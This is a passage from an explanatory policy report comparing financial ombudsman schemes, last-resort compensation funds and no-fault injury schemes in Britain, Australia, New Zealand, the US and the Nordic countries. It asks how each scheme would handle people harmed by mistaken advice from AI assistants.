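The consumer groups have the stronger argument on flexibility, because courts also apply broad standards to events that have already happened. When the House of Lords recognised a duty of care for careless statements in *Hedley Byrne*, it was considering a bank reference written years earlier, and few lawyers would say that the judges should have left the law unchanged. But a firm that loses before the ombudsman cannot seek permission to appeal, as a bank usually can after losing an important court case. The firms are more persuasive when they complain that they have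 no way to correct a bad decision that affects thousands of other customers.

### Where the reforms stand

The government announced its reforms in July 2025, received 601 responses to its consultation and published its final plans in March 2026. The reforms need an Act of Parliament. The Financial Services and Markets Bill had passed the House of Lords and reached committee stage in the House of Commons by late November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). Until it becomes law, the open "fair and reasonable" test still applies.

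Under the government's plans, if a firm had met its obligations under the FCA rules relevant to part of a complaint, the ombudsman would have to find that it acted fairly on that part. The ombudsman would have to read those rules in line with the FCA's purpose in making them. If a rule was ambiguous, the ombudsman would have to ask the FCA what it meant, and the FCA would have 30 days to respond. The open test would still apply where no FCA rule covers the point.

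It is not obvious how much this would change, because some FCA rules are nearly as broad as the test itself. The Consumer Duty, notably, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their retail customers, and an ombudsman deciding whether a firm met that duty would still have plenty of discretion. HM Treasury recognises the difficulty and plans to create a power to exclude particular rules from the new test or treat them differently. The law firm Osborne Clarke regards the Consumer Duty's unresolved position and the lack of an appeal as material gaps for firms.

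The Bill would also add an absolute limit of ten years from the event. At present, someone can still complain after fifteen years if they could not have known about the problem sooner. The FCA could make exceptions, which the government expects to cover long-term products such as pensions. Some industry respondents thought ten years was too long, and some consumer representatives opposed any absolute limit.

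The Financial Ombudsman Service has made smaller changes under its existing powers. An amended rule, in force since 1 October 2026, confirms that it judges a firm by the standards that applied when the firm acted. The ombudsman treats this as a clarification and applies it to every current and future complaint. It had also proposed to stop considering good industry practice, but still considers it while Parliament debates the Bill.

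New grounds for dismissing complaints took effect on the same day. The ombudsman can now turn away a case better suited to a court, the police or another dispute process, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Consumer groups worry about people who have a good complaint and nowhere else to take it. The ombudsman has rarely dismissed complaints so far, turning away just over 1,000 of the more than 225,000 cases it resolved in 2024/25.

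### Levies, case fees and who pays when the firm wins

The ombudsman receives almost all its income from the firms it covers. In 2026/27 its compulsory levy will raise £86 million, up from £71 million the year before. Fees for individual cases, including those it bills to large firms in advance, should bring in about £173 million, or two-thirds of its total income of £261 million.

A firm normally pays £680 for a case whether it wins or loses. This is hard on a firm that did nothing wrong, and it gives every firm a reason to settle a £200 complaint itself, even a doubtful one. The £2,000 annual allowance covers nearly three fees, so a small adviser with one complaint in a year pays nothing beyond the levy. Most cases are about a few very large firms. The ombudsman expected its advance billing to cover only about 100 businesses but over 80% of its caseload.

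When a professional representative, such as a claims management company, brings the complaint, the fees depend on the result:

| Result of a represented case | Firm pays | Representative pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer wins | £680 | £80 | £760 |
| Firm wins | £500 | £260 | £760 |

The ombudsman receives the same total whichever side wins, but the result changes who pays. Representatives have their own £2,000 allowance, and consumers who complain for themselves pay nothing. Representatives of all kinds, including lawyers and family members, brought 10% of cases in April to June 2026, down from 45% a year earlier, according to International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter*.

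Resolving a case should cost £991 on average in 2026/27, down from £1,219 the year before. A £680 fee does not cover this, and the levy helps to make up the difference. Much of the fall comes from around 60,000 complaints about commission on car loans, which staff had largely prepared in earlier years and now expect to close in bulk. A new kind of complaint, with no settled approach and no prepared files, would probably cost more than £991. Even £991 is far more than the loss in a dispute about £40 of savings interest.

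The ombudsman wants to replace the flat fee with charges based on how far a complaint gets, possibly from 2027/28. It also plans a registration stage, in which staff would check that a complaint is within its remit and ready to investigate before giving it to a caseworker. It began testing this approach on fraud cases in October 2026. But asking for more evidence at the start may put people off. In a YouGov survey for the ombudsman, around a quarter said that earlier requests could make them less likely to pursue a complaint.

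### How many people win, and how long they wait

The number of complaints changes sharply from year to year. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 305,900 in 2024/25, expected about 210,000 in 2025/26, and planned for 199,000 this year. It expects 273,100 in 2027/28, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026). It reported receiving 53,600 from April to June 2026, most commonly about current accounts.

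Consumers lose more often than they win. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 26% of the cases it resolved in April to June 2026, or 30% excluding car loan complaints. The Service reported a rate of 33% for July to September 2025. The rate depends heavily on which cases finish in a given quarter, so it is a poor guide to whether firms are behaving better.

Even a quick decision can take months. In April to June 2026, 51% of cases closed within three months of an investigation starting, compared with 46% a year before. The target for 2026/27, which excludes car loans, is 50% within three months and 80% within six. These figures do not include the eight weeks the firm had at the beginning. The man with the pension could easily wait eight months for his money, which is still much faster than most contested lawsuits.

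Lawsuits about the commission and an FCA pause on complaint handling kept the ombudsman from deciding the car loan complaints, and about 92,900 were waiting by spring 2026. It still had to pay its staff. It had budgeted for a £40.5 million deficit in 2025/26, partly to run down surplus reserves, and later raised the forecast to £59 million. It aims to hold enough money for three to five months of spending, which helps, but a single mistake repeated across a big industry could use that up.

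### Independence and judicial review

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA appoints the ombudsman's board, and the Treasury must approve the chair. The terms of appointment must secure board members' independence from the FCA in running the scheme. The board appoints the ombudsmen, and the FCA approves the annual budget. Firms pay for the service, but they do not choose who decides their cases and cannot withhold payment when they dislike the decisions.

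Under the reforms, the Treasury would appoint the chair and have to approve the choice of Chief Ombudsman, who would take overall responsibility for every decision. The Treasury presents this as accountability for a more powerful post. Giving this role to a ministry that also wants financial firms to invest and grow carries an obvious risk, even if the ministry never interferes in a case. The government dropped the idea of making the ombudsman a subsidiary of the FCA after a large majority of respondents opposed it, many because they feared for the ombudsman's independence.

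Neither side can appeal a final decision on its merits. Some firms asked for a right of appeal, but the government refused because appeals would make the process slower and more expensive. The only way to challenge a final decision is judicial review, in which a court considers whether the ombudsman misunderstood the law, followed an unfair procedure or reached a conclusion that no reasonable ombudsman could have reached. A judge cannot overturn a decision just because he or she would have decided the complaint differently. If the challenge succeeds, the case normally goes back to the ombudsman for a new decision.

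One judicial review can still hold up many complaints. When the ombudsman published its plans for 2026/27, one was pending about how its six-year time limit applies to claims that a loan created an unfair relationship between lender and borrower, so it was unclear whether some complaints already in the queue had been made in time.

### The Australian version

Australia merged three complaints bodies into the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) in November 2018. It handles roughly 100,000 complaints a year. AFCA is a private company that the government authorises, and by law its board must have an independent chair and equal numbers of directors with consumer and industry experience, a balance not required of the British board.

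| | Financial Ombudsman Service | AFCA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must belong | Firms with a financial regulator's permission | Firms licensed to provide financial services or credit to consumers, and most pension fund trustees |
| Firm's time to answer first | Eight weeks for most complaints | 30 days for most complaints |
| Highest award | £455,000 | A$631,500 (roughly £300,000) for most complaints; no cap for pension funds |
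| Cases without a fee | £2,000 allowance a year | First five complaints a year |
| Fee for later cases | Usually £680, at any stage | Rises with the stage the complaint reaches |
| Appeal | None | To the Federal Court, on points of law, for pension fund complaints only |

Like the British ombudsman, Australia's AFCA decides complaints by what is fair in all the circumstances, and its decisions bind the firm only if the consumer accepts them.

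The main difference for firms is that in Australia, a company that settles at once is charged much less than one that insists on a formal decision. The British ombudsman now hopes to create the same incentive. The Australian pension appeals also weaken the British government's claim that any appeal is incompatible with a quick and simple service, because an appeal limited to points of law doesn't let every unhappy firm argue its case again.

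### What the model needs in order to work

All of this assumes that the consumer can name the responsible firm. In the original pension case, with an AI assistant instead of an adviser, he can, because the provider's name is on the app. This is harder for the couple whose agent left them uninsured, because they dealt with an AI company, an old insurer and a new one. Both insurers already belong to the ombudsman's scheme, so the couple could complain about either. They would probably lose, because the old insurer ended its policy when asked and the new one started its policy on the date requested.

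A complaint must also be about a firm that is required to take part in the scheme. The pension complaint fails this test because an ordinary chatbot provider has no FCA permission, so the ombudsman would reject it, as it would a complaint about the friend in the pub. A human broker who moved the couple's insurance would need permission and would therefore be covered, but the company behind their AI agent might not be.

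Britain has a voluntary scheme for some firms that the compulsory scheme doesn't cover, and it accounts for about 11,000 of the complaints expected this year. But the companies most likely to lose complaints have the least reason to volunteer. The ombudsman is also cautious about widening the voluntary scheme, and declined to extend it to "buy now, pay later" credit because it saw little benefit.

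Records are less of a problem than they might seem. FCA rules make an adviser keep notes of the advice, and an investigator can draw conclusions if the notes are missing. The man with the pension has kept his conversation, which is a better record than most people have of a meeting with an adviser. Only the provider can supply what the conversation doesn't show, which is the version of the model that produced it and the instructions the provider had given the model. In the agent case, the investigator would want the couple's instructions and a log of what the agent did, and the insurers' files would confirm the gap from Friday to Monday.

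Finally, the ombudsman needs some idea of how a reasonable firm would have behaved. Human advisers must follow FCA rules on suitable advice. No equivalent rule sets how accurate a general-purpose assistant must be about tax, so the pension complaint would depend on the open test, which the government plans to keep where FCA rules don't cover the issue. An ombudsman could easily find that the answer was wrong, but it would be harder to decide whether a provider that warned that the assistant could make mistakes had treated the man unfairly.

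The couple are better placed on this point than they were under the law of misstatement, because an ombudsman can consider what a firm did or failed to do as well as what it told people. Somebody would still have to decide whether a cheap software agent must meet the same standard as a human broker. The long dispute over payment protection insurance is a good reason to decide this before complaints arrive.

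## Funds that pay when a firm has failed

If the adviser's firm had gone out of business, the man with the pension would have to turn to a fund of last resort for his £18,000. Such a fund pays compensation that the firm already owed and can no longer pay, so it pays nothing if the firm did nothing wrong. The disappointed investor, for example, would still have no claim if a firm had recommended his share fund and collapsed a week later.

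### How the British fund decides a claim

The Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) begins by declaring a firm in default, which means finding that it is unable, or likely to be unable, to pay the claims against it. Most of these firms are in administration or liquidation, but the FSCS can also declare a default when a firm has stopped trading and has no money.

The firm must have been authorised, and the claim must concern an activity that the fund protects. These activities include taking deposits, insurance, investment business, and advising on and arranging mortgages, but the fund does not protect mortgages themselves.

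When a bank fails, the fund can use the bank's records to see what each customer is owed, and it aims to repay most people within seven working days. Claims about bad advice take longer because staff have to work out what the adviser recommended, whether it was suitable and what the customer would otherwise have had. FSCS's *Outlook* (2026) reports that the fund made close to 12,000 decisions on advice claims in 2025/26 and rejected a larger share than it had expected. The fund still paid more than £125 million that year for unsuitable investment and pension advice, according to Professional Adviser's *FSCS pays out more than £125m for unsuitable advice* (2026).

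The fund's test is narrower than the ombudsman's. The failed firm must have had a civil liability to the customer, meaning it owed a debt or damages that a court would have recognised. Unfair treatment alone is not enough. For a regulated adviser, the two tests often give the same result, because a consumer can sue over a breach of many FCA rules. The results could easily differ for an AI company that those rules do not cover.

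The fund also pays less than the ombudsman can award. Its limit for bad investment advice is still £85,000 per person for each failed firm, although the limit for deposits rose from £85,000 to £120,000 in December 2025. Someone who lost £200,000 could recover all of it from a solvent adviser through the ombudsman. If the adviser had failed, the fund would pay £85,000 and the person would probably lose the other £115,000.

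### Who pays for failures in Britain

The fund divides financial firms into classes by the kind of business they do, and firms in each class pay mainly for failures in that class. The table shows the May 2026 forecast for 2026/27 and omits classes with no levy.

| Class | Expected compensation | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| General insurers | £109m | £88m |
| Investment and pension advice and sales | £108m | £75m |
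| Investment managers and pension operators | £39m | £29m |
| Banks, building societies and credit unions | £10m | £22m |
| Life insurers and pension providers | None | £11m |
| Mortgage brokers and lenders | £0.4m | £4m |

In all, the fund expected to pay £267 million in compensation and to levy £247 million. Firms pay separately for its general running costs, which largely explains why the levies in the table add up to less than the total. Money left over from the previous year and recoveries from failed firms keep the levy below what the fund spends. The fund's budget for running costs in 2026/27 is £108 million, according to FSCS's *Budget Update* (2026), including £11 million for a larger credit facility so that it can borrow quickly if a big firm fails.

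Life insurers and pension providers pay £11 million, although the fund expects none of them to fail. Companies that make financial products cover about a quarter of the levy for the firms that sell or advise on those products, on the reasoning that they profit from the sales. Advisers and sellers therefore receive £28 million from other classes this year.

Each class also has an annual limit, which is £240 million for the class that includes advisers. If the cost of failures exceeds a class's limit, other classes contribute through the retail pool. FSCS does not expect to need the pool in 2026/27. But levies can change quickly. The fund cut its forecast for this year from £342 million to £247 million, and it now expects £360 million for 2027/28, according to Professional Adviser's *FSCS forecasts £360m levy for 2027/28* (2026).

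After paying a customer, the fund can take over that customer's rights and claim against the failed firm's remaining assets and against others who share responsibility. It recovered £34 million in 2025/26 and now expects to recover £43 million this year, about a sixth of the compensation it expects to pay. Other firms therefore permanently bear most of the cost of a failure.

### Australia's scheme and the collapse of Dixon Advisory

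Australia had no comparable fund for bad advice until April 2024, when the Compensation Scheme of Last Resort opened. A not-for-profit company runs it, and it pays up to A$150,000 (roughly £70,000) per claim, according to The Adviser's *CSLR special levy to be applied across all sectors*. To claim, a customer must first win a decision from AFCA, the Australian ombudsman, and then show that the firm has not paid it. This saves the scheme from judging the advice again, but AFCA has to investigate firms that no longer exist, and the scheme has to pay AFCA's fees when those firms can't.

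Australia's Compensation Scheme of Last Resort covers financial advice, lending, credit broking and securities dealing. By law it can raise no more than A$250 million a year in total and A$20 million from any one of these four sectors, unless the responsible minister approves a special levy (Australian Treasury consultation paper, *Compensation Scheme of Last Resort*, 2025).

The limit for financial advice lasted one full year. Dixon Advisory, which had steered clients' retirement savings into a property fund run by its own corporate group, went into administration in January 2022. More than 2,000 of its clients had complained by then or would soon do so. Dixon's parent company stayed in business. In January 2025 the scheme published a much higher estimate for the following year. Dew (2025), in *CSLR advice levy skyrockets in FY26*, attributed the increase to claims about Dixon and a second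 failed adviser, United Global Capital.

| Financial year | Cost of the whole scheme | Part due to financial advice | Special levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | A$24.1m | A$18.5m | None |
| 2025–26 | A$75.7m | A$67.3m | A$47.3m |
| 2026–27 | A$198.1m | About A$190m | A$170.3m |

In December 2025 the minister spread the A$47.3 million shortfall for 2025–26 across 23 groups in the financial industry, including advisers. He could instead have charged advisers alone, paid victims more slowly, or left the shortfall for later years. Advisers paid the largest share, about 22%, or A$665 each, according to *CSLR special levy*, a page by ASIC, the Australian regulator that collects the money. If he had charged only advisers, each would have owed about A$3,000.

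The cost then more than doubled. *CSLR levy jumps $60.7m after revision* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports that the scheme first estimated A$137.5 million for 2026–27, then added A$60.7 million in July 2026. Two investment funds, Shield and First Guardian, had collapsed after taking retirement savings from more than 11,000 people. The advisers who recommended the funds are among the four groups that normally pay, but the companies that run such funds are not. The scheme had warned that complaints about the two collapses could add A$110 million in compensation and A$15 million in AFCA fees, according to *Shield, First Guardian could add further $125m to FY27 CSLR levy* (Professional Planner, 2025).

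At the expected average of A$99,750 per decision, A$110 million would compensate only about 1,100 people. The scheme will not have to pay everyone else, because Macquarie and Netwealth, two solvent companies that offered the funds to their members, agreed to compensate those members. But the 2026–27 total is already within A$52 million of the most the scheme can raise in a year.

### What the Australian government is changing

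The Australian Treasury's *Protecting Consumers and the Promise of Superannuation in an Evolving Financial Ecosystem* (2026) sets out reforms the government announced in August 2026, most of which still need legislation. The most important one for customers would limit the scheme's payments to actual losses for complaints that reach AFCA after 30 June 2027. Suppose someone invested A$100,000 on bad advice, got back A$80,000, and would have had A$130,000 in a suitable investment. AFCA could still order the adviser to pay A$50,000, but if the adviser had failed, the scheme would pay A$20,000.

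This would save money without requiring anyone to reopen AFCA's decision, but it makes a customer's compensation depend on whether the adviser is still in business. It also leaves some uncertainty about losses like the one in the pension case. The law firm Allens describes the limit as covering actual investment losses (Soljo, Nikoloudis and colleagues, 2026, *Treasury unveils measured policy responses to Shield and First Guardian collapses*). The man with the pension lost £18,000 to tax without any investment falling in value. His loss is real, but the legislation would need to make clear that a loss like his counts.

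The government also wants a fixed formula for special levies, known as a waterfall, instead of a new argument each year. Three tiers of payers would cover costs above the annual limit in turn, and self-managed pension funds, which people run for themselves, would be added to the third. ASFA, which represents large pension funds, objected in *Building a sustainable compensation scheme of last resort* (2026) to an earlier version that made those funds permanent contributors. It argues that their members would pay for failures elsewhere out of their retirement savings.

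The package also includes stronger recovery powers. Accounting Times reported that the consultation found the scheme's existing rights to pursue others after paying a victim too narrow to recover much. Stronger powers matter in cases like Dixon's, where the parent company was solvent, but they would help only if the parent or another company was legally responsible.

### The complaint that careful firms pay for failed ones

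Mortgage brokers have the best grounds for complaint. From April 2024 to June 2026 the scheme paid A$952,532 for nine claims against seven failed credit brokers, according to Tchetchenian's *Running costs make up bulk of brokers’ FY27–28 CSLR levy* (2026). Brokers' share of the special levy for 2026–27 alone is A$7.79 million, about eight times as much. The rate for each broker's representative rose in one year from A$5.72 to A$156.81, and one business reported a bill of more than A$800,000. Tchetchenian's *FBAA blasts soaring CSLR levies as ‘fundamentally unfair’ to brokers* (2026) quotes the head of a brokers' association as saying that small businesses were paying for losses "they had absolutely no role in creating".

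Financial advisers make a similar argument. In Riskinfo's *Sustainability Concerns Drive CSLR Consultation* (2026), the head of their association pointed out that a shrinking number of advisers pays the largest share, though they had nothing to do with the misconduct.

The usual reply is that these levies were never meant to be based on blame. The firm at fault has no money, so the loss must fall on its customers, on taxpayers or on other firms. The Australian Treasury says that no part of the funding model depends on an industry's direct culpability. Other firms also benefit, because people are more willing to use an industry when they know they are protected. In a survey of 1,072 British adults for FSCS, 76% said they were likely to save or invest more when its protection was in place. FSCS has an interest in that result, and people do not always do what they say in surveys, but the effect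 is plausible. Consumer groups made the same point about confidence in Consumer Action's *Submission* (2026), and also called for more firms to contribute and for better prevention.

The reply works well for financial advisers, who depend on the public's trust in advice, but less well for mortgage brokers, whose customers probably never think about Dixon Advisory. The Treasury recognises that repeated special levies could also lead firms to leave the industry or restructure to avoid them, which would leave fewer firms to pay the next levy. A separate worry is moral hazard, the possibility that protection encourages firms to take more risk.

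### The pension case against a large AI provider

If Google provides the man's assistant, it can afford to compensate him, since its parent company takes in £18,000 every few seconds. A fund of last resort would not help him, even if Parliament made every AI company join one, because Google would not be in default. He would still have to prove that Google owed him anything.

Some AI companies are less financially secure than Google. Several well-known ones have spent far more than they earned for years, and a company that can pay claims today might not be able to after a bad year or a very large number of claims. That is a reason to monitor their finances, but for now a user with an ordinary claim against one of them needs a cheap way to get it decided far more than a guarantee that it will be paid.

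### The pension case against a failed start-up

Now suppose the man used a two-year-old start-up's pension app, which runs on a large company's model. The app gives him the same wrong answer and he loses the same £18,000, but the start-up goes into liquidation before he complains. The start-up can't pay him, so what he recovers depends mainly on whether it was authorised.

If the start-up was not authorised, the existing British fund will reject his claim. He can claim in the liquidation along with the landlord and the other unsecured creditors. If he can show that the start-up was legally liable, and these creditors receive 5p in the pound, he gets £900. He might recover more if the start-up had insurance for bad advice, since English law lets a claimant claim directly from an insolvent company's insurer. Authorised advisers must have this kind of insurance, but an unauthorised start-up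 may have none.

If the start-up had the FCA's permission to advise on pensions, he is in a much stronger position. The fund would declare the start-up in default and check whether it had been legally liable for the advice. If so, the fund would pay the full £18,000, since his loss is far below the £85,000 limit. The money would come mostly from human financial advisers, who belong to the same funding class as the start-up and might reasonably resent paying for harm caused by a competitor's software.

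The fund could then take over his rights and seek payment from someone else, most naturally the company that built the underlying model. That company has money but is not necessarily responsible. It may have sold the start-up general access to the model and known nothing about pensions, and a contract between the two companies may limit what it owes. Macquarie and Netwealth repaid their members after a regulator examined their own conduct in offering the funds, and a model developer's conduct would need similar scrutiny.

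The collapse of one AI start-up could also push a levy past its limit. Dixon gave similar advice to thousands of people, and its collapse alone took Australian advisers past their annual levy limit. A pension app gives everyone answers from the same model, so one uncorrected mistake about tax bands could produce thousands of valid claims against a company with twenty employees. If a new fund covered only AI start-ups, the surviving companies would probably be too small to pay for such a failure, and the fund would need money from larger companies from the beginning.

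### Models with no operator

Some people download a model that its developer has published for anyone to use and run it on their own computer, without a provider. If the man with the pension did this and got the wrong answer, he may not have dealt with any company. The developer might be a foreign laboratory, a university or a group of volunteers that has since broken up.

A fund of last resort does not fit this case, because the user must first have a valid claim against somebody. Publishing a model free of charge is very different from taking responsibility for one person's tax advice, so the user would struggle to establish a claim even if the developer were easy to find and had plenty of money.

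Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, compensates people injured by drivers who cannot be traced. But those drivers owed a duty to other road users, and the victim still has to show that the driver was at fault. A scheme for downloaded models would often have to pay when no one who owed the victim a duty was at fault, and it would need a different reason for making other AI companies contribute.

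## Schemes that compensate injury without proof of fault

A no-fault scheme could in principle pay someone harmed by a downloaded model, because the claimant would not have to identify anyone who was careless. The scheme would still need a rule about which injuries count, or it would pay for every illness and accident. Legislators have written that rule in very different ways.

### The exchange in workers' compensation

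Workers' compensation is the oldest of the modern schemes. Germany introduced it in 1884, and most American states followed in the 1910s. A worker who loses two fingers in a machine gets medical treatment and part of the lost wages without proving that the employer was at fault. In return, an American worker usually can't sue the employer and gets nothing for pain. The employer pays for many more injuries than courts would have required, but each one costs less and an insurer can predict the total.

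The worker must still show that the injury arose from the job. This is easy when a machine injures two fingers, but much harder with a bad back or a heart attack at a desk.

Later schemes kept the basic exchange but changed its terms:

| Scheme | What the claimant must show | Who pays | What the claimant gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American workers' compensation | The injury arose from the job | Employers, usually through insurance | Suing the employer, in most cases |
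| New Zealand | An injury of a kind the law covers | Employers, earners, motorists and taxpayers | Suing for compensation |
| US vaccine scheme | A listed injury within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused it | Vaccine buyers, through a tax on each dose | Suing, if they accept the award |
| Swedish patient insurance | An avoidable injury from healthcare | Healthcare providers, through insurance | Nothing, but they can't collect twice |

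### What counts as an injury in New Zealand

New Zealand went furthest in compensating injury without proof of fault. In 1967 a royal commission reported that lawsuits and workers' compensation both fell clearly short of a satisfactory system (Todd, 2011, *Treatment Injury in New Zealand*). At the time, a worker could claim compensation for falling off a ladder at the factory, but usually not for falling off one at home. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs the country's scheme, now pays in both cases.

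The *Accident Compensation Act 2001* covers death, physical injury and a few kinds of mental injury, such as those that follow from a physical injury or a sexual crime. It also covers damage to dentures, other than wear and tear, under a provision the High Court quoted in *Accident Compensation Corporation v D* (2023). It does not cover ordinary illness, so someone who goes blind in a car crash receives much more than someone who goes blind from disease, although they need the same help.

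Medical treatment is hard to place on either side of this boundary, because most patients are ill before anyone treats them. The Act deals with this through a category called treatment injury. The injury must happen while a person is seeking or receiving treatment from a registered health professional, the treatment must have caused it, and it must not be a necessary part or ordinary consequence of that treatment. An unexpected nerve injury may qualify, but a surgical scar doesn't, and neither does the mere fact that treatment didn't work. Treatment includes diagnosis and a failure to treat in time, so a patient can claim for a missed diagnosis, but only for the extra harm it caused.

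If the Act covers an injury, the claimant may not "bring proceedings independently of this Act" for damages in a New Zealand court (quoted in *Allen & Ors v Depuy International Ltd*). One exception is exemplary damages, which punish outrageous behaviour, according to Mondaq's *High Court reaffirms New Zealand's stance on suing for personal injury*.

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) already covers some harm from AI advice. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a man in Wellington that a wall isn't holding anything up, and the ceiling falls on him when he removes it. His injury is an accidental injury like any other, so ACC pays for his treatment and he can't sue the AI company for compensation. The company pays nothing towards that claim.

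### What the New Zealand scheme costs

ACC receives more than two million claims a year and manages its money in five accounts, none of which may subsidise another, according to ACC's *Service Agreement 2025–2026* (2025). Employers pay for injuries at work, earners for most of their other injuries and motorists for injuries on the road. The government pays for people without earnings. Treatment injuries have their own account, which draws on earners' levies and government money.

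Most claims are small, but a few are very expensive. *Two million injury claims hit ACC in a single year* (Libatique, 2026) reports that road injuries made up less than 2% of claims in 2025 but cost nearly ten times as much per claim as sports injuries. ACC replaces 80% of lost earnings after the first week, up to a limit that rose to NZ$2,466.20 a week (roughly £1,100) in July 2026, according to *ACC weekly compensation ceiling rises under new index review* (Libatique, 2026).

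ACC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows a deficit of NZ$1.5 billion for the year, down from NZ$7.2 billion the year before. The deficit for the nine months to March 2026 was only NZ$62 million, according to ACC's *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report* (2026). But ACC has promised some injured people decades of support. It expects to pay NZ$63.6 billion for existing claims and has investments of NZ$51.1 billion, according to Insurance Business' *ACC's rehabilitation gains mask a growing levy risk*.

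ACC blamed the 2024 deficit partly on court decisions that had expanded the scheme (RNZ, 2024). One ruling, in December 2023, widened eligibility for people with mental injuries from sexual abuse or assault. Such claims added NZ$541 million to the strain on ACC's liabilities in 2024/25, largely through backdated weekly payments. In another case, the New Zealand Court of Appeal (2025) considered whether ACC covered a man who was living abroad when he was physically hurt but in New Zealand when the resulting mental injury developed. After fifty years, people still dispute what the scheme covers, and those it excludes often have injuries just as serious as those it compensates.

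### How an American vaccine claim works

The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program covers only injuries from the 16 types of vaccine on its list. Congress created it in 1986, after a wave of lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market and led others to raise prices, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026).

A person who believes a vaccine injured them files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. Government medical staff review the records, and government lawyers may contest the claim. A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, then decides the claim, holding a hearing if necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes this process.

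The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) uses a Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and the time within which the first symptom must appear. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, generally has to begin within four hours. If someone's reaction fits the table's definition and starts in time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. A petitioner whose injury is not on the table must prove that the vaccine caused it (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). Under the leading court decision, this requires a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the injury, a logical sequence showing that it did, and suitable timing.

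Results vary widely by vaccine. *Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, which helps run the scheme, covers resolved petitions filed from 2006 to 2024. The scheme paid 86% of petitioners who named a flu vaccine first, but only 25% of those who named the HPV vaccine first. It also dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in the 2011 and 2012 financial years, largely because special masters had found no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism.

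An award does not prove that the vaccine caused the injury. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine was the cause. A special master or judge had to decide for the petitioner in only 534 of the 11,050 petitions compensated from 2006 to 2024.

Awards cover medical care and lost earnings without an overall limit. Payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000, and the death benefit is a flat $250,000. Congress has never raised either figure. A petitioner can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, or withdraw and sue if there is no decision after 240 days. However, the law generally bars damages for unavoidable side effects.

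### The vaccine fund and its backlog

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The tax is 75 cents on a flu vaccine and $2.25 on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, according to the archived government page *Vaccine Injury*. Buyers pay the same tax regardless of how many claims a manufacturer's vaccine has produced.

Rizek put the fund's balance at $4.70 billion in November 2025. In the 2025 financial year, the scheme cost $314 million and the tax raised $131 million. Interest of $169 million covered much of the difference. The scheme can afford to spend more than the tax raises as long as successful claims are rare, at about two for every million doses distributed.

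The bigger problem is delay, as a decision usually takes two to three years. The law allows only eight special masters, as it did when there were far fewer claims. People filed 1,301 petitions in the 2025 financial year, 62% more than ten years earlier, and more than 3,400 were waiting at the end of that year.

People injured by COVID-19 vaccines have to use a separate no-fault scheme for public health emergencies. It has no injury table for those vaccines, offers no hearing before a judge and does not pay for lawyers. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 of them eligible, or about 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some of the others failed for lack of medical records, but few people would call this the quick and reliable payment that no-fault compensation is supposed to offer.

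### Political pressure on the injury table

The health secretary can change the table without a new Act of Congress, but must first consult an advisory commission and the public. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office and wants the scheme to cover more conditions, including autism. STAT's *RFK Jr. is moving to remake a little-known vaccine panel* (2026) reported that he removed at least four of the commission's nine members before their terms ended. Some of his allies want to add as many as 300 conditions.

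Kennedy had not changed the list by October 2026, when he launched a wider effort to record health problems after vaccination. The list still contained 14 injuries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. Adding a condition as common as autism could bankrupt the fund, and it would give official backing to a link between vaccines and autism that researchers have looked for and not found.

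Two bills before Congress, neither yet law, would change vaccine injury compensation in very different ways. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would require at least ten special masters, raise the tax and the limits on damages, and let people with COVID-19 vaccine claims use the main scheme, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett's *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2025) would remove the manufacturers' protection from lawsuits.

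### Avoidable injuries in the Nordic countries

Sweden began insuring patients against treatment injuries in 1975, and Finland, Norway and Denmark later set up their own schemes. None of the four schemes uses a list of eligible injuries. In Sweden, assessors mainly consider whether the injury was avoidable, comparing the care with what an experienced specialist would have provided.

If a surgeon damages a nerve while competently using an accepted technique, a negligence claim would probably fail. The Swedish scheme can still pay if another available technique would have met the patient's needs with less risk, even if this became clear only afterwards. Assessors can't use hindsight in the same way for a missed diagnosis. They consider whether an experienced specialist would have recognised the signs present at the time.

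Denmark has a similar specialist standard and also a rule for rare, severe complications. Under this rule, patients can receive compensation for an unavoidable injury if it was much worse than someone with their illness should reasonably have to tolerate.

The main Swedish insurer, Löf, has recently received somewhat under 20,000 claims a year and pays roughly four in ten. The Danish scheme accepts about a third. Most patients who apply to either therefore get nothing, although neither scheme requires them to prove carelessness. Swedish patients can go to court instead, but few do, because claiming on the insurance is free and the insurer investigates the claim for them.

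### Cost and speed compared with lawsuits

No-fault schemes are usually compared with American medical malpractice litigation. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined 1,452 closed claims. On average, claims were resolved five years after the injury, and lawyers, experts and other administration cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

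New Zealand's accident compensation law gives the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) 21 days to decide a straightforward claim and at most nine months to decide a complicated one. Treatment injury claims count as complicated. If ACC misses the deadline, the claimant automatically has cover. Nordic insurers typically decide within about a year.

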